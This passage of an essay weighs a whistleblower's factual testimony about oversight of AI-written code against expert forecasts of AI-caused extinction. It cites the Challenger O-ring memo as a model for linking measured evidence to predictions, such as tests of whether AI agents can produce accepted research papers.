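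Whistleblowers have special authority because they know facts that outsiders don't, so Coxon deserves to be believed about how carefully staff check AI-written code, at least until an auditor investigates. But he and Hubinger speak only as experts about the chance of extinction, and other experts disagree with them. The law makes a similar distinction by requiring a "specific" danger.

A single warning can contain both a measurement and a prediction. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 began with measured damage to a nozzle joint and went on to predict the loss of a shuttle, and the measurement gave managers a reason to take the prediction seriously. AI researchers could connect the two more often by naming the steps that would have to come before the outcome they fear. Coxon's forecast, for example, assumes that AI will soon improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues test that possibility repeatedly,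 and so far expert reviewers have rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in those tests. If reviewers start accepting such papers, researchers will have measured evidence for one part of the forecast.
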